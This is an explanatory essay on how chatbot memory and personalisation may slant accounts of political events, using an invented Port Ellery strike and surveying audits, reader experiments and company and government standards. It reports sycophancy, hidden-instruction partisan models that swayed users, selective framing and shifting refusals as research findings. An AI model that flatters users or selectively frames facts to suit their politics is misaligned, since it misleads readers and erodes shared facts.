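ChatGPT saves most of the memories in a typical account without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found no direct command behind 96% of the memories in the real users' accounts it studied. The researchers searched for explicit phrases, so they may have missed some indirect requests. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that ChatGPT made 95.36% of 7,051 memory updates automatically.

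OpenAI told users on its help page that "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers", but it also explained in its documentation that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked. For most people in the Princeton audit, memory probably contained things they had mentioned for other reasons. If so, a change in the slant of their answers was tailoring they hadn't requested, even though they had left memory on.

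A memory about one subject can affect an answer about another. *PersistBench* (2026), a set of tests for stored memories, calls this cross-domain leakage. In the Port Ellery example, a note that the user once wanted help with a customs form might lead a chatbot to emphasise the strike's cost to importers. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* tested 13 models and found that user profiles and retrieved memories worsened their results by an average of 45.9% on irrelevant personalisation and 61.7% on sycophancy. That study generated its test cases automatically to look for these problems, so its figures can't predict how often they occur in ordinary accounts. The Princeton audit suggests that the average effect on political slant is far smaller.

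Users may have trouble noticing the effect. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites a 2026 paper by Chang and Chen as evidence that personalisation can change a chatbot's answers even when the chatbot doesn't mention it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment that followed users over several sessions, people whose chatbot had a memory rated its responses as no more or less appropriate, and the chatbot as no more or less competent, than a control group did. Participants were not asked to spot tailoring, but the results give no reason to expect that users would notice a shift of 0.1 points in an account of a rally.

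ChatGPT's feature arrived in 2024, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, Perplexity and xAI have since added similar ones (Metaxa and Engler, 2026, *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*). These companies may store different information and use it differently, so the Princeton figures can't be applied to their products without new tests.

### Why an API test may not describe the product

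Many of the experiments on tailored answers use an application programming interface (API), which lets a researcher's software send text directly to a model. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but ChatGPT adds standing instructions, search tools, filters and memory to the model. In October 2026, before the midterms, OpenAI also added details of registration, deadlines and polling places from the organisation Democracy Works, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). A test that sent questions to the model alone could miss the effect of that information.

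*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model's responses can differ between the API and the chat interface. The researchers had a language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas and hold 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. They used each of 14 opening messages in four conversations, one with each model through each route. OpenAI's documentation presented the API versions as a way to test the models people used in ChatGPT.

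Two research assistants graded how often and how strongly each reply showed behaviour such as sycophancy or pushback. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface. ChatGPT-5 showed less through the API, though the difference was smaller. An API test can therefore overstate or understate the harmful behaviour in the chat interface.

The graders' overall scores agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.52), and 14 conversations per condition is a small sample. None of the conversations involved describing news. The researchers used temporary chats, which excluded memory, so the results are evidence that other parts of the product affect its behaviour.

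A larger comparison found a smaller gap on standard tests. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by sending identical questions through the API and the chatbot interface, usually within seconds of each other. Memory was off, and each question was run five times. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, and repeat answers agreed 2.1 points more often.

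Copying publicly circulated versions of the companies' standing instructions and changing the settings available through the API did not reliably remove the gap. The companies don't reveal exactly which model produces each chat reply, so some of the gap could come from differences between models. Because repeated replies agree less in the consumer product than through the API, a researcher who measured chance variation through the API and then compared users in the consumer product might underestimate that variation and mistake some of it for tailoring.

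Answers from people's own accounts can differ even more from API answers. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025), 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users pasted 13 prompts into their own chatbots. Most prompts asked for five recommendations, such as films or restaurants. When the prompt asked for companies, the API answers included Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% for answers from people's accounts.

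That study can't show how much of the variety came from personalisation, because the users' answers also passed through the chat interface and the study didn't compare them with answers from the same accounts with memory off. The Princeton audit avoids this problem by changing only the memory setting. It found a small effect on slant, which is consistent with the large variety in recommendations because there are many reasonable lists of companies but far fewer ways to report where a Senate candidate stands.

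In the 2025 study, researchers also tried to imitate real users by giving the API invented profiles or past conversations. The profiles produced the most varied answers, often more varied than those from real accounts. Persona experiments may therefore exaggerate how much answers differ in ordinary use, perhaps because a short profile makes personal details prominent, while an account's memory may contain little that relates to the question. This may partly explain why a user's stated politics seem to affect answers so much more than memory does, though no experiment has compared the two using the same questions and product.

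### The LLM Election Observatory

The LLM Election Observatory, an MIT-led project, is collecting a broader record of political answers by tracking how popular chatbots answer questions about the midterms and where they get their information, according to MIT News' *What AI chatbots are saying about the midterms* (2026). Chara Podimata, one of its leaders, also co-wrote Cen and colleagues' study of the 2024 election. MIT News' summary of a New York Times article quotes her as saying that little was known about how chatbots' political information differs between demographic groups, political identities and places.

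The project had not yet established how much answers varied by user or in what direction. Hsu reported in September 2026, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that the researchers considered it too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy and were still working out how to analyse the data with statistical rigour. Another of the project's leaders, Adam Berinsky, nevertheless said that voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

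The Princeton researchers criticised audits of this kind, naming the Observatory as an example, for not considering how people use chatbots. An audit that adds a line about the user to each prompt measures the effect of telling the chatbot who the user is. It can't show what a chatbot would infer from a person's stored conversations.

Regular monitoring has a different strength. It records how a chatbot answers at the time, which nobody can test later. AI Watchman, a system built by Metaxa and Engler, sends models the same questions every week. In September 2025, it found that GPT-5 refused prompts about abortion more often while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication. The refusal rate returned to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler could not establish the cause, but a single audit in another week would have missed the rise.

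Researchers could combine regular monitoring with tests on real accounts. If the same volunteers let an extension query ChatGPT about one event every week, with memory on and off, researchers could see whether the difference between the two answers grows as ChatGPT stores more memories. They would need to keep the test questions out of memory, or later answers might reflect the study instead of the users' ordinary conversations.

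## Experiments on how readers respond to differently framed accounts

The Princeton audit measured the slant of ChatGPT's answers, but not its effect on readers. Other researchers have given people slanted or rewritten accounts and then asked about their opinions, trust in the text or memory of the facts. Most of these experiments assign the texts at random, so a conservative is as likely as a liberal to read the liberal version. This isolates the effect of a text on its readers, but it doesn't reproduce tailored news, in which each group would mostly read its own version.

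### A strike and a student protest in four versions

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 people in the United States short accounts of two events. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when about 65,000 workers stopped work from February 6 to 11. The other was a 1968 campaign by university students for courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour.

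Each participant read about both events in one of four versions, all factually accurate. One came from Wikipedia, and another was GPT-4o's default summary, written under instructions to act as a historian and teacher. GPT-4o wrote the other two after the researchers gave it a set of liberal or conservative opinions to adopt. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

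| Version | Average opinion | Readers who differed significantly from Wikipedia readers |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| Default GPT-4o | 3.57 | All readers combined, but no single political group |
| Liberal GPT-4o | 3.67 | All readers combined, and each political group (liberals, moderates and conservatives) |
| Conservative GPT-4o | 3.36 | All readers combined, but conservatives were the only single group |

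The default summary had a small effect, equivalent to one reader in ten moving by one point on the scale. Both averages were about halfway between moderate and somewhat liberal, though Shu and colleagues describe the effect as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one.

The evidence for this effect is also weaker than the evidence for the liberal version's effect. When the researchers analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found moderate evidence that the default summary had no effect in each group. If it had no effect in any group, it can't have moved the average reader. The effect may have been real but too small to detect in the smaller groups, or chance may have contributed to the overall result.

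The Wikipedia text may have had its own slant, so the comparison also doesn't show that GPT-4o's default account was slanted in an absolute sense. But the researchers found that GPT-4o tended to use a liberal framing in its default summaries of other events, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans.

The results for each group allow a rough estimate of how tailoring might affect the gap between liberals and conservatives. Compared with Wikipedia, the liberal version moved liberals 0.21 points and conservatives 0.19 points in the liberal direction, so the gap would hardly change if everyone read it. But the conservative version moved conservatives 0.17 points the other way. If each group read the version that matched its politics, the gap would widen by about 0.38 points. A chatbot's memory would probably widen it less, because the researchers had deliberately given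 the model political views.

The choice of events matters too. Dolan (2026) reported in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* that the researchers deliberately chose events few people know well. Daniel Karell, the Yale sociologist who co-wrote the study, said they would probably have found no effect for the attacks of September 11, 2001, because many people already hold firm views about them. Breaking news may be more like the Seattle strike, since few people have a settled view of a story on its first day. But people often have settled views of the politicians or groups involved.

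### What readers remembered

In *Generating the Past*, the same team (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) also tested what readers learned from the four versions, apparently with the same participants, who answered multiple-choice questions about facts from each event. Readers of the default summaries scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than readers of the Wikipedia text, more than three times the size of the effect on opinions (0.14). One possible reason is that GPT-4o wrote shorter, simpler sentences.

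Readers of the liberal and conservative summaries also scored higher than Wikipedia readers, and the conservative group scored slightly higher than the other two GPT-4o groups. People can therefore learn the same facts from differently slanted accounts and form somewhat different opinions.

But the researchers asked only questions that readers could answer from any of the four versions. Slant could have lowered scores by distracting readers or making them distrust the text, but not by leaving out the answer. A similar test on the two original accounts of the Port Ellery strike could ask only about the walkout and the return to work, so the warehouse worker and the importer might both get full marks despite the facts missing from their accounts.

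### Whether readers notice slant

*When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) found that readers hardly distinguished between balanced and one-sided versions of a news article. The article was about local emergency managers who no longer counted on help from FEMA, the US disaster agency. The researchers used GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 to produce four versions, combining neutral or highly emotional language with several perspectives or only one. Each version had 45 readers, and another 45 people read the original. The table shows their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

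| Version | Bias | Trustworthiness | Imbalance of arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.00 | 5.38 | 5.33 |
| Neutral, balanced | 4.80 | 5.27 | 5.27 |
| Neutral, one-sided | 5.02 | 5.20 | 5.42 |
| Emotional, balanced | 5.36 | 5.44 | 5.53 |
| Emotional, one-sided | 5.16 | 5.42 | 5.38 |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance, apart from weak evidence that emotional language made the article seem more biased. Readers rated the one-sided versions as no less balanced than the others, even though the prompts had told the models to omit opposing views. Three political scientists who checked the rewrites beforehand could see the changes, but they could compare them with the original. Participants read only one version, so they could not easily tell what was missing.

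On a five-point scale, readers' average disgust rose from 2.62 for the original to 3.36 for each of the two emotional versions, and their average anxiety rose from 2.84 to 3.53 for the emotional, one-sided version. An account can therefore upset readers more without seeming much less fair to them.

The lack of differences in the ratings may partly reflect careless participants. Khatiwada and colleagues discarded 115 of the 225 sets of written comments for reasons such as copied text, irrelevance or signs of AI writing, but they kept those participants' ratings. With 45 people per version, the study was also too small to detect subtle effects reliably.

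Afterwards, the researchers told the participants that AI had modified their article, showed them the original and asked for new ratings. According to the abstract, disclosure modestly improved trust, but in the results average trust fell by about a quarter of a point. The disclosure itself may not have caused the drop, because participants had also just seen the original.

A chatbot conversation gives people more chances to notice a slant, since they can ask questions and challenge the answers. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to GPT-3.5-turbo, now several generations old. Hidden instructions made the model liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants discussed two little-known political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. They also divided a city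 budget among four services, asked the model for feedback and revised their figures.

Participants tended to move towards the model's side, even when it was not their own. Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety's share of the budget by an average of 6.6 percentage points and raised education's by 5.0. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 points and raised that of veterans' services by 5.5. In the discussions of political topics, about 81% of participants began by asking what the topic was, so the model influenced people who had come to it for information.

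The three versions of the model used similar persuasion techniques but different frames. For example, the conservative version emphasized safety and veterans' sacrifices more, while the liberal version referred to a more equitable society. This was emphasis framing, and readers of tailored news might encounter the same kind of difference.

About 54% of those who used a partisan model said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the neutral model's users said the same about it. If half of those users did, the participants were barely better than chance at detecting bias.

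Participants who noticed the bias were influenced about as much as those who did not. Fisher and colleagues caution that they could not randomly assign people to notice it, and that the sample may have been too small to detect a protective effect, so the result is weak evidence that noticing bias gives no protection. People who said they knew more about AI than most appeared less affected, but in only a few of the comparisons.

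### What readers count as neutral

An account that readers judge to be neutral may still be inaccurate or incomplete. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Andrew Hall of Stanford and two colleagues asked 24 models 30 political questions and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. For 18 of the questions, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Both Democrats and Republicans perceived this slant, though Republicans thought it was stronger.

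The researchers then told the models to take a neutral stance. Participants found the new answers less biased and of higher quality, and were more willing to trust them. These answers tended to present both sides, acknowledge uncertainty and include words such as "complex" and "balance". On the death penalty, for example, a Google model gave strong arguments for and against it and noted that Americans had reached no consensus. By contrast, participants judged an Alibaba model's answer to be left-leaning. It argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or whether executions deter crime.

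Giving both sides is a sensible standard for questions about values but works less well for accounts of events. A report on the Port Ellery strike could give the union and the company a paragraph each, call the dispute complex and still leave out the plan to cut night crews. Most readers would probably find this report neutral. Hall warned that what users see as neutral may be factually wrong, and that some users may find a plain statement of the facts biased.

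A headline can also seem more complete without containing more facts. The experiments in *Can AI Debias the News?* used ten opinion headlines, with their short descriptions, from the liberal news channel MSNBC. In the first experiment, o3-mini replaced emotional words with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism". The 176 Republicans in the analysis read some headlines in the original wording and others in the milder wording. The milder wording did not affect how much they trusted a headline, whether they thought it told the whole story or whether they would consider its point of view.

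A separate group of conservatives saw the two versions side by side and rated the milder one slightly less biased (59.4 out of 100, compared with 63.1). As with the article about FEMA, people who compare versions may notice differences that have little effect on those who see only one.

In the second experiment, o3-mini rewrote the same headlines in the conservative style described earlier. One example in its prompt changed "None of us are safe from a lawless White House" to "Concerns grow over unlawful actions by the current White House". Conservatives trusted the rewritten headlines more than the originals, found them more complete and were more willing to engage with them. The prompt instructed the model not to add facts, so the headlines probably seemed more complete because of their style. Liberals did not react against the rewritten headlines, which suggests that in this case one version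 could have served both groups.

The researchers also asked six OpenAI models to predict the results by role-playing the participants. All six wrongly predicted that the milder words in the first experiment would have an effect, and three wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly in the second. Simulated readers are therefore a poor substitute for real ones in this kind of research.

### Fact-checking by politically slanted chatbots

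He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information…*, tested whether people trust a chatbot less when it does not share their politics. They built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1, restricted one to left-leaning news sources and the other to right-leaning ones, and told each to express the principles of its side. Both chatbots opened with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable and had instructions to cite an established fact-checking organisation where possible.

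The 705 participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a scale of 1 to 5, asked a chatbot about each headline and then rated their trust again. In the first experiment, everyone used both chatbots, each for four headlines. In the second, participants chose one chatbot for all eight. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline and verdict | Both chatbots assigned | One chatbot chosen |
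|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Participants' trust in a headline followed the chatbot's verdict even when the verdict was wrong, and the chatbot's politics made little difference. The main exception was true headlines that favoured the side the participant opposed. A correct verdict raised trust in these headlines less when the participant saw the chatbot as politically distant than when it seemed more moderate.

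The two chatbots could differ little on the facts, since both relied on the same fact-checkers and were right about most headlines. The results show that people will accept a clear verdict from a chatbot on the other side, but not what happens when two chatbots leave out different facts, because an omission gives readers no verdict to accept or reject.

Of these studies, the second experiment came closest to giving each group its own version. Participants could choose their chatbot, and 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one while 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Before using the chatbots, the two groups trusted true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press about equally. After a chatbot correctly judged these headlines true, conservatives trusted them less than liberals did. This gap did not appear in the first experiment, in which everyone used both chatbots.

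The gap was small, and different people took part in the two experiments, so the choice of chatbot may not have caused it. He and colleagues suggest that differences like this may partly reflect conservatives' distrust of the fact-checking sites that both chatbots cited. Still, the gap is a reason to test what happens when each group relies on its own source.

### Two groups with two accounts

No published experiment appears to have given two groups differently tailored accounts of the same event and then tested which facts both groups knew. Researchers could do this with the two original accounts of the Port Ellery strike by pairing each union member with a business owner. In some pairs both people would read the same account, and in the others each would read the one written for their group. Everyone would then answer questions about all ten facts, including those that appeared in only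 one account.

People forget some of what they read, so pairs who had read the same account would provide the baseline. Suppose each reader remembers 70% of the facts in an account, independently of the other. Two people who had read the same six facts would both remember an average of 2.9 of them (6 × 0.7 × 0.7). Two people whose accounts had only two facts in common would both remember about one. Tailoring would account for this difference of nearly two facts, and forgetting would account for the rest of the shortfall from six.

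Existing experiments measured responses during or soon after reading. Researchers would need to test people again later to learn whether an effect on opinion fades within days or grows as someone reads many accounts with the same slant. Karell raised the possibility that it grows but said this needed further research. Facts missing from an account may matter less over time if readers learn them elsewhere, so researchers should also ask people in later tests what other news about the event they had seen.

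The texts should also come from chatbots given realistic information about each reader, such as the memory from an ordinary account. Researchers had asked for the slant in the liberal and conservative summaries of the Seattle strike and in the partisan versions of GPT-3.5-turbo. Their effects show that framing can influence readers, but not how much influence the smaller differences between the texts ordinary users receive would have.

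## Whether such variation is harmful, appropriate or merely adaptive

Measuring how much two accounts of the Port Ellery strike differ can't show whether a chatbot should have written them differently. Critics of tailored news think it flatters people and deprives them of shared facts. Its defenders see it as ordinary good communication, since speakers have always adjusted to their listeners. Most of the differences may be too small to matter.

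### Shared facts, hidden omissions and flattery

People who disagree about an event can argue usefully only if they know roughly the same things about it. An importer who hasn't heard of the plan to cut night crews will probably find the strikers unreasonable, and a union member who doesn't know about the rejected pay rise may think the importer is simply hostile to unions. Some of the media professionals Yu and colleagues interviewed worried about this. One defended "the things that everyone has to know", and another compared shared news to a campfire where people gather to talk.

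Readers of tailored news also can't see what has been left out. A partisan newspaper has a reputation, and anyone can compare it with a rival, but a chatbot writes its account for one person, who has no other version to check it against and may not suspect that one could exist.

Personalised models may also flatter their users. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, predicted that such models would confirm what users already believed, and that the combined effect would be a more divided society. They also warned about profiling, in which a model assumes that someone shares the preferences of similar people. The warehouse worker who mentioned her union might get an account that suits a typical union member, even if she thinks the dockworkers were wrong to strike.

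The evidence is weakest on polarisation. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues noted in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) that researchers had begun to question whether filter bubbles, in which people see only what confirms their views, make them more partisan. Social media may divide people mainly by promoting the most divisive posts. People may also be divided because they have false ideas about their opponents. US Republicans believed 32% of Democrats identified as LGBTQ, when the figure was 6%. Democrats believed 38% of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when 2% did.

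That reply doesn't answer the complaint about missing facts. Even if tailored news made nobody more hostile, the importer would still be judging the strike without knowing why it began. A better reply is that people never all had the same facts, because they have always read different newspapers or none. One manager in Malaysia questioned whether a single public sphere exists. But even if people already share few facts about an event, that hardly justifies reducing the number further.

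### If people choose different chatbots

Giving everyone the same account could also divide people, by driving some to a chatbot that suits them better. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, describe a possible spiral in which Democrats and Republicans choose different chatbots, companies retrain each chatbot on feedback from its own users, and the growing differences attract even more one-sided audiences.

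Some evidence supports the first step. In an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. This happened even when participants were paid for accurate answers.

To test the second step, the researchers trained two copies of each of three open models, one on simulated feedback from a 90% Democratic audience and the other on simulated feedback from a 90% Republican audience. The two copies then chose different answers to 12% of 160 new survey questions for Mistral-7B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 41% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. In all 15 runs, the copy trained for the mostly Democratic audience gave more Democratic answers on average.

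Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, because the main experiment did not compare copies trained on the same mix of feedback. A single test on a smaller Qwen model provides a rough baseline. Its copies disagreed on 31.9% of questions when each learned from its own audience, but on 3.8% when both learned from the general population. Companies could therefore limit the spiral by pooling feedback, although competitors have little reason to share theirs.

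Törnberg and colleagues then simulated 5,000 users and four models. Small initial differences grew only when users cared enough about a model's politics and models responded strongly enough to feedback. The researchers don't predict that the market will split, and their 90/10 audiences were deliberately extreme.

Some chatbots already cater to one political side. In tests for Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a chatbot from the social network Gab gave conservative answers to almost every question on two political quizzes. It rated Democrats 20 out of 100 and Republicans 70.

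A chatbot that tailors its answers to each user's politics could reduce the pressure to switch, since a conservative who finds ChatGPT congenial has less reason to leave it. In an exploratory test, Törnberg and colleagues trained models on feedback that named each user's party. Mistral, whose copies had diverged least in the main experiment, then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19% to 24% of questions. Qwen, whose copies had diverged most, did so for 3% to 4%. The researchers ran this test once per model, so the contrast is only suggestive. Differences within one chatbot would also be harder to detect than differences between chatbots. Anyone can ask Grok and Claude the same question, but it is hard to compare the answers that two strangers get from ChatGPT.

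### Audience design and the case for tailoring

The linguist Allan Bell developed an influential theory of how speakers adjust to listeners in *Language Style as Audience Design* (1984). He had studied New Zealand newsreaders who each worked for two radio stations. They spoke more formally on the station with the higher-status audience, where they were less likely, for example, to pronounce "writer" like "rider". They read similar news in the same studios for both stations, and little except the audience differed, so Bell concluded that they were adapting to their listeners.

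The listeners hadn't asked the newsreaders to change their pronunciation and probably never noticed, but it is hard to see how the change harmed them. Tailoring is therefore not wrong merely because it is unrequested or unannounced. However, the newsreaders didn't change the news itself, so their example doesn't show that tailoring content is also harmless.

Bell also distinguished the people a speaker addresses from others who may be listening. A union leader speaking at a rally knows that reporters may be in the crowd, and so is less likely to make claims the company could easily disprove. Usually nobody else is listening to a chatbot conversation, so no outsider can object to a one-sided account.

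Readers often need different content as well as different words. A ten-year-old needs a short account that explains the reason for the strike. A nurse at the local hospital may want to know about injuries and the size of night crews, while an investor in the port company needs the cost and the chances of another stoppage. A single account that covered all of this in detail would be too long for the child and tedious for the others.

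*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) makes a more general case for tailoring. Preference training combines the judgments of many raters. If 60% of them prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, the model learns to be direct and serves the 40% badly. By this argument, a uniform account is already tailored to the majority. Giving everyone the same account may also make their opinions more alike. Gârbacea cites research in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

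Gârbacea accepts that facts and safety-critical information should be the same for everyone, while style, length and technical level can follow the user's preferences. On value-laden topics, Gârbacea would allow models to adapt only with safeguards, such as telling users what the system has inferred about them and letting them correct it.

Emphasis in news is hard to place in this scheme. It can change what readers think a strike was about, which can affect how they vote, whether they join a union and which companies they deal with. Those choices affect other people, which is Gârbacea's reason for keeping some things universal. Yet Gârbacea groups emphasis with style and tone, as safe to personalise because it mainly affects the user.

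Gârbacea also reports that personalised models do 15% to 30% better on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks. But LaMP measures how closely a model's output matches what a particular user would write or choose. A flattering account of the strike might closely match a reader's preferences and still leave them badly informed.

The professionals in the study by Yu and colleagues were willing to let AI change the language, length, format and tone of a report, but wanted journalists to control its facts, interpretation and stance. This division is hard to maintain, because shortening a report means choosing which facts to drop. One journalist said that cutting a story for social media could remove important context or add the interpretation of whoever cut it.

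Adapting to what people know is also easier to defend than adapting to what they value. Kirk and colleagues defend some adaptation to values, arguing that otherwise a company and a small group of raters would choose the values for everybody. But they point out that users can have their own cultural outlook and still want a balanced answer. The warehouse worker, for example, may strongly support unions and still want to know that this one turned down a pay rise.

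### When differences are too small to matter

Every account of the strike has to leave out some of the facts. If a chatbot mentions crew sizes slightly earlier to a dockworker than to an importer, the difference may matter no more than one due to chance. In the Princeton audit, the average effect of memory was small, about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale.

Tailored messages may also be less persuasive than people fear. Summerfield and colleagues reviewed three experiments on political messages written by language models, and none found a significant difference between the effects of targeted and untargeted messages on people's attitudes. However, the models are now old, and the experiments tested persuasion rather than knowledge. A tailored account could leave someone without an important fact even if it was no more persuasive than any other.

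A small effect can matter when many people use a chatbot, because tailored answers could widen the gap between liberals and conservatives without changing average opinion.

A chatbot can also divide people without flattering them, by choosing facts for their relevance to each group. Suppose it tells dockworkers about night crews and importers about costs, purely because those facts affect them. The two groups could end up with as few facts in common as if the chatbot had taken sides. This should bother anyone who mainly wants people to share the same facts, but not necessarily someone who mainly objects to flattery. The claim that a difference is merely adaptive is most convincing when every version contains the important facts and only their order or level of detail changes.

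### What developers and governments ask for

Kirk and colleagues proposed dividing decisions about personalisation among three levels. The company that provides a model would block content that is very likely to be illegal. That company, or another that builds a product on the model, could add its own rules, such as requiring several viewpoints on contentious topics. Users could then personalise the model within those limits. Almost everything in an account of a strike is legal, so under this framework companies would decide which facts every reader gets.

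Most current standards focus on a model's overall slant, which can miss tailoring because opposite slants for two groups cancel out in an average.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave, and it was still the company's formal framework in March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The February 2025 version separated rules that users can change only by asking explicitly from guidelines that context or the user's history can also override. According to the list in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, users had to ask explicitly to change the rules on taking an objective point of view and avoiding sycophancy.

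Under these rules, ChatGPT could learn from past conversations that a user likes informal language, but it should not treat a history of pro-union remarks as a request for the union's side. OpenAI has also committed to not letting personalisation override higher-ranking principles in ChatGPT. The Spec therefore covers differences between users, at least in principle. It gives less guidance on which facts an objective account must contain.

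OpenAI's political-bias test uses about 500 prompts, including questions on the same topic worded from different political perspectives. It can reveal whether ChatGPT adopts the slant of a question, one way that answers differ between users. It does not test whether answers to the same question change with the user's stored memory or stated identity. The news report *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* argued that what OpenAI calls bias looks more like sycophancy.

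In its constitution for Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to treat people across the political spectrum fairly and to give balanced information on contested questions. Anthropic also counts selective framing as deception if it is meant to create a false impression, even when every statement is true. The account of the strike given to the warehouse worker comes close to fitting this description. But the rule depends on intent, and a model could leave out the arrests without meaning to mislead her.

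Anthropic's even-handedness test gives a model the same request from two opposing political perspectives, such as an essay defending each party's approach to healthcare, and compares the quality of the replies. A model could do well by giving both sides equally helpful but one-sided accounts. A separate score for acknowledging opposing views would reveal some of these cases. The test still doesn't check whether two people who ask the same neutral question get the same facts.

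Brookings criticised both companies for revealing too little about how they developed their tests and whether anyone outside the companies had audited them. Anthropic has released its prompts and grading instructions, so others can at least repeat its test.

In the United States, a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, limits federal agencies to buying language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Brookings objected that the order's definition of ideological bias is broad, since it includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. The order bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. It does not require models to give different users the same facts, and it covers only models the government buys.

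European law addresses differences between users more directly, but mainly differences in which stories they are shown. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a recommendation option that doesn't rely on profiling. The AI Act generally requires publishers to disclose when text on matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Yu and colleagues point out that an editor who approves an original report has not checked that every AI-generated version keeps its essential facts.

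### A common first answer

As a way to limit unrequested tailoring, Sarah Cen, who led the study of chatbots during the 2024 US election, suggested to Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, that it could be better to begin with "a fairly generic answer" to a political question and let the conversation shape the rest. In the port strike, the importer and the warehouse worker would both first get the same short account, including the crew cuts and the rejected pay rise, before the importer asked about shipping delays or the worker asked about safety.

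This would mean that users had asked for much of the tailoring. It would also make a chatbot easier to audit, because researchers could compare the first answers given to different users. Cen thinks slowing the exchange down is valuable, though people who want a quick answer may disagree.

However, a generic answer can have its own slant, which everyone would then receive. Some people would read no further. Others would reveal more about themselves with each question, so later answers could drift towards their side. The proposal also needs an exception for readers who can't follow the standard version, such as a child who has already asked for simple words.

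### Four questions for judging an account

Whether an account is acceptable depends first on whether someone asked for it to be tailored. A user who asks for the union's case has chosen a one-sided account and can ask for the company's case next. A request carries less weight when it comes from someone other than the reader, such as an editor who orders a version for teenagers. In either case, a request doesn't justify false statements.

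Whether the reader knows about the tailoring also matters. A general notice that answers may be personalised does little to help the warehouse worker. A specific one, such as "This account focuses on safety and leaves out the pay offer", would let her ask for the rest. But a chatbot that can identify an important omission could usually just include the missing fact. Disclosure is more useful when the user has asked for a short answer and some facts have to be left out.

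Variation matters most when an account omits a fact that would change the reader's judgment. The reason the strike began could change someone's view of who was responsible, but the day of the week it ended probably wouldn't. People on each side may disagree about which facts are essential, so one solution would be to ask both union members and business owners to mark the essential facts in the record, and to include any fact that most of either group marked. The list would also have to depend on the question, since someone who only wants to know whether the port is open doesn't need the history of the dispute.

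A model may change its description of an event to suit the reader's needs or their allegiance. Varying one while keeping the other the same can help show which the model is responding to. For example, two importers who need the same information about shipping during a strike should get the same facts, even if only one of them supports it. Readers' needs are a better reason than their allegiance for choosing what to emphasise, but they don't justify leaving out information readers would need to judge the event.

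### Four accounts of the port strike

The table applies these questions to four invented accounts.

| Reader | Requested? | Does the reader know? | Is an important fact missing? | Need or allegiance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year-old | Yes | Yes | No | Need |
| Importer planning deliveries | Yes | Yes | Not for his question | Need |
| Warehouse worker in a union | No | No | Yes | Probably allegiance |
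| Dockworker on the night shift | No | No | Yes | Could be either |

The ten-year-old asks for an explanation in simple words and reads:

> Most of the people who load ships at Port Ellery stopped working for three days. The company wanted fewer people to work at night, and the workers' leaders said that would be dangerous. The company said it needed to save money. Now someone will try to help them agree.

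This leaves out the arrests, the broken leg and most of the numbers, but it gives the cause and both sides' reasons. The most debatable omission is the rejected pay rise, because an older child who wanted to decide which side was right should probably hear about it.

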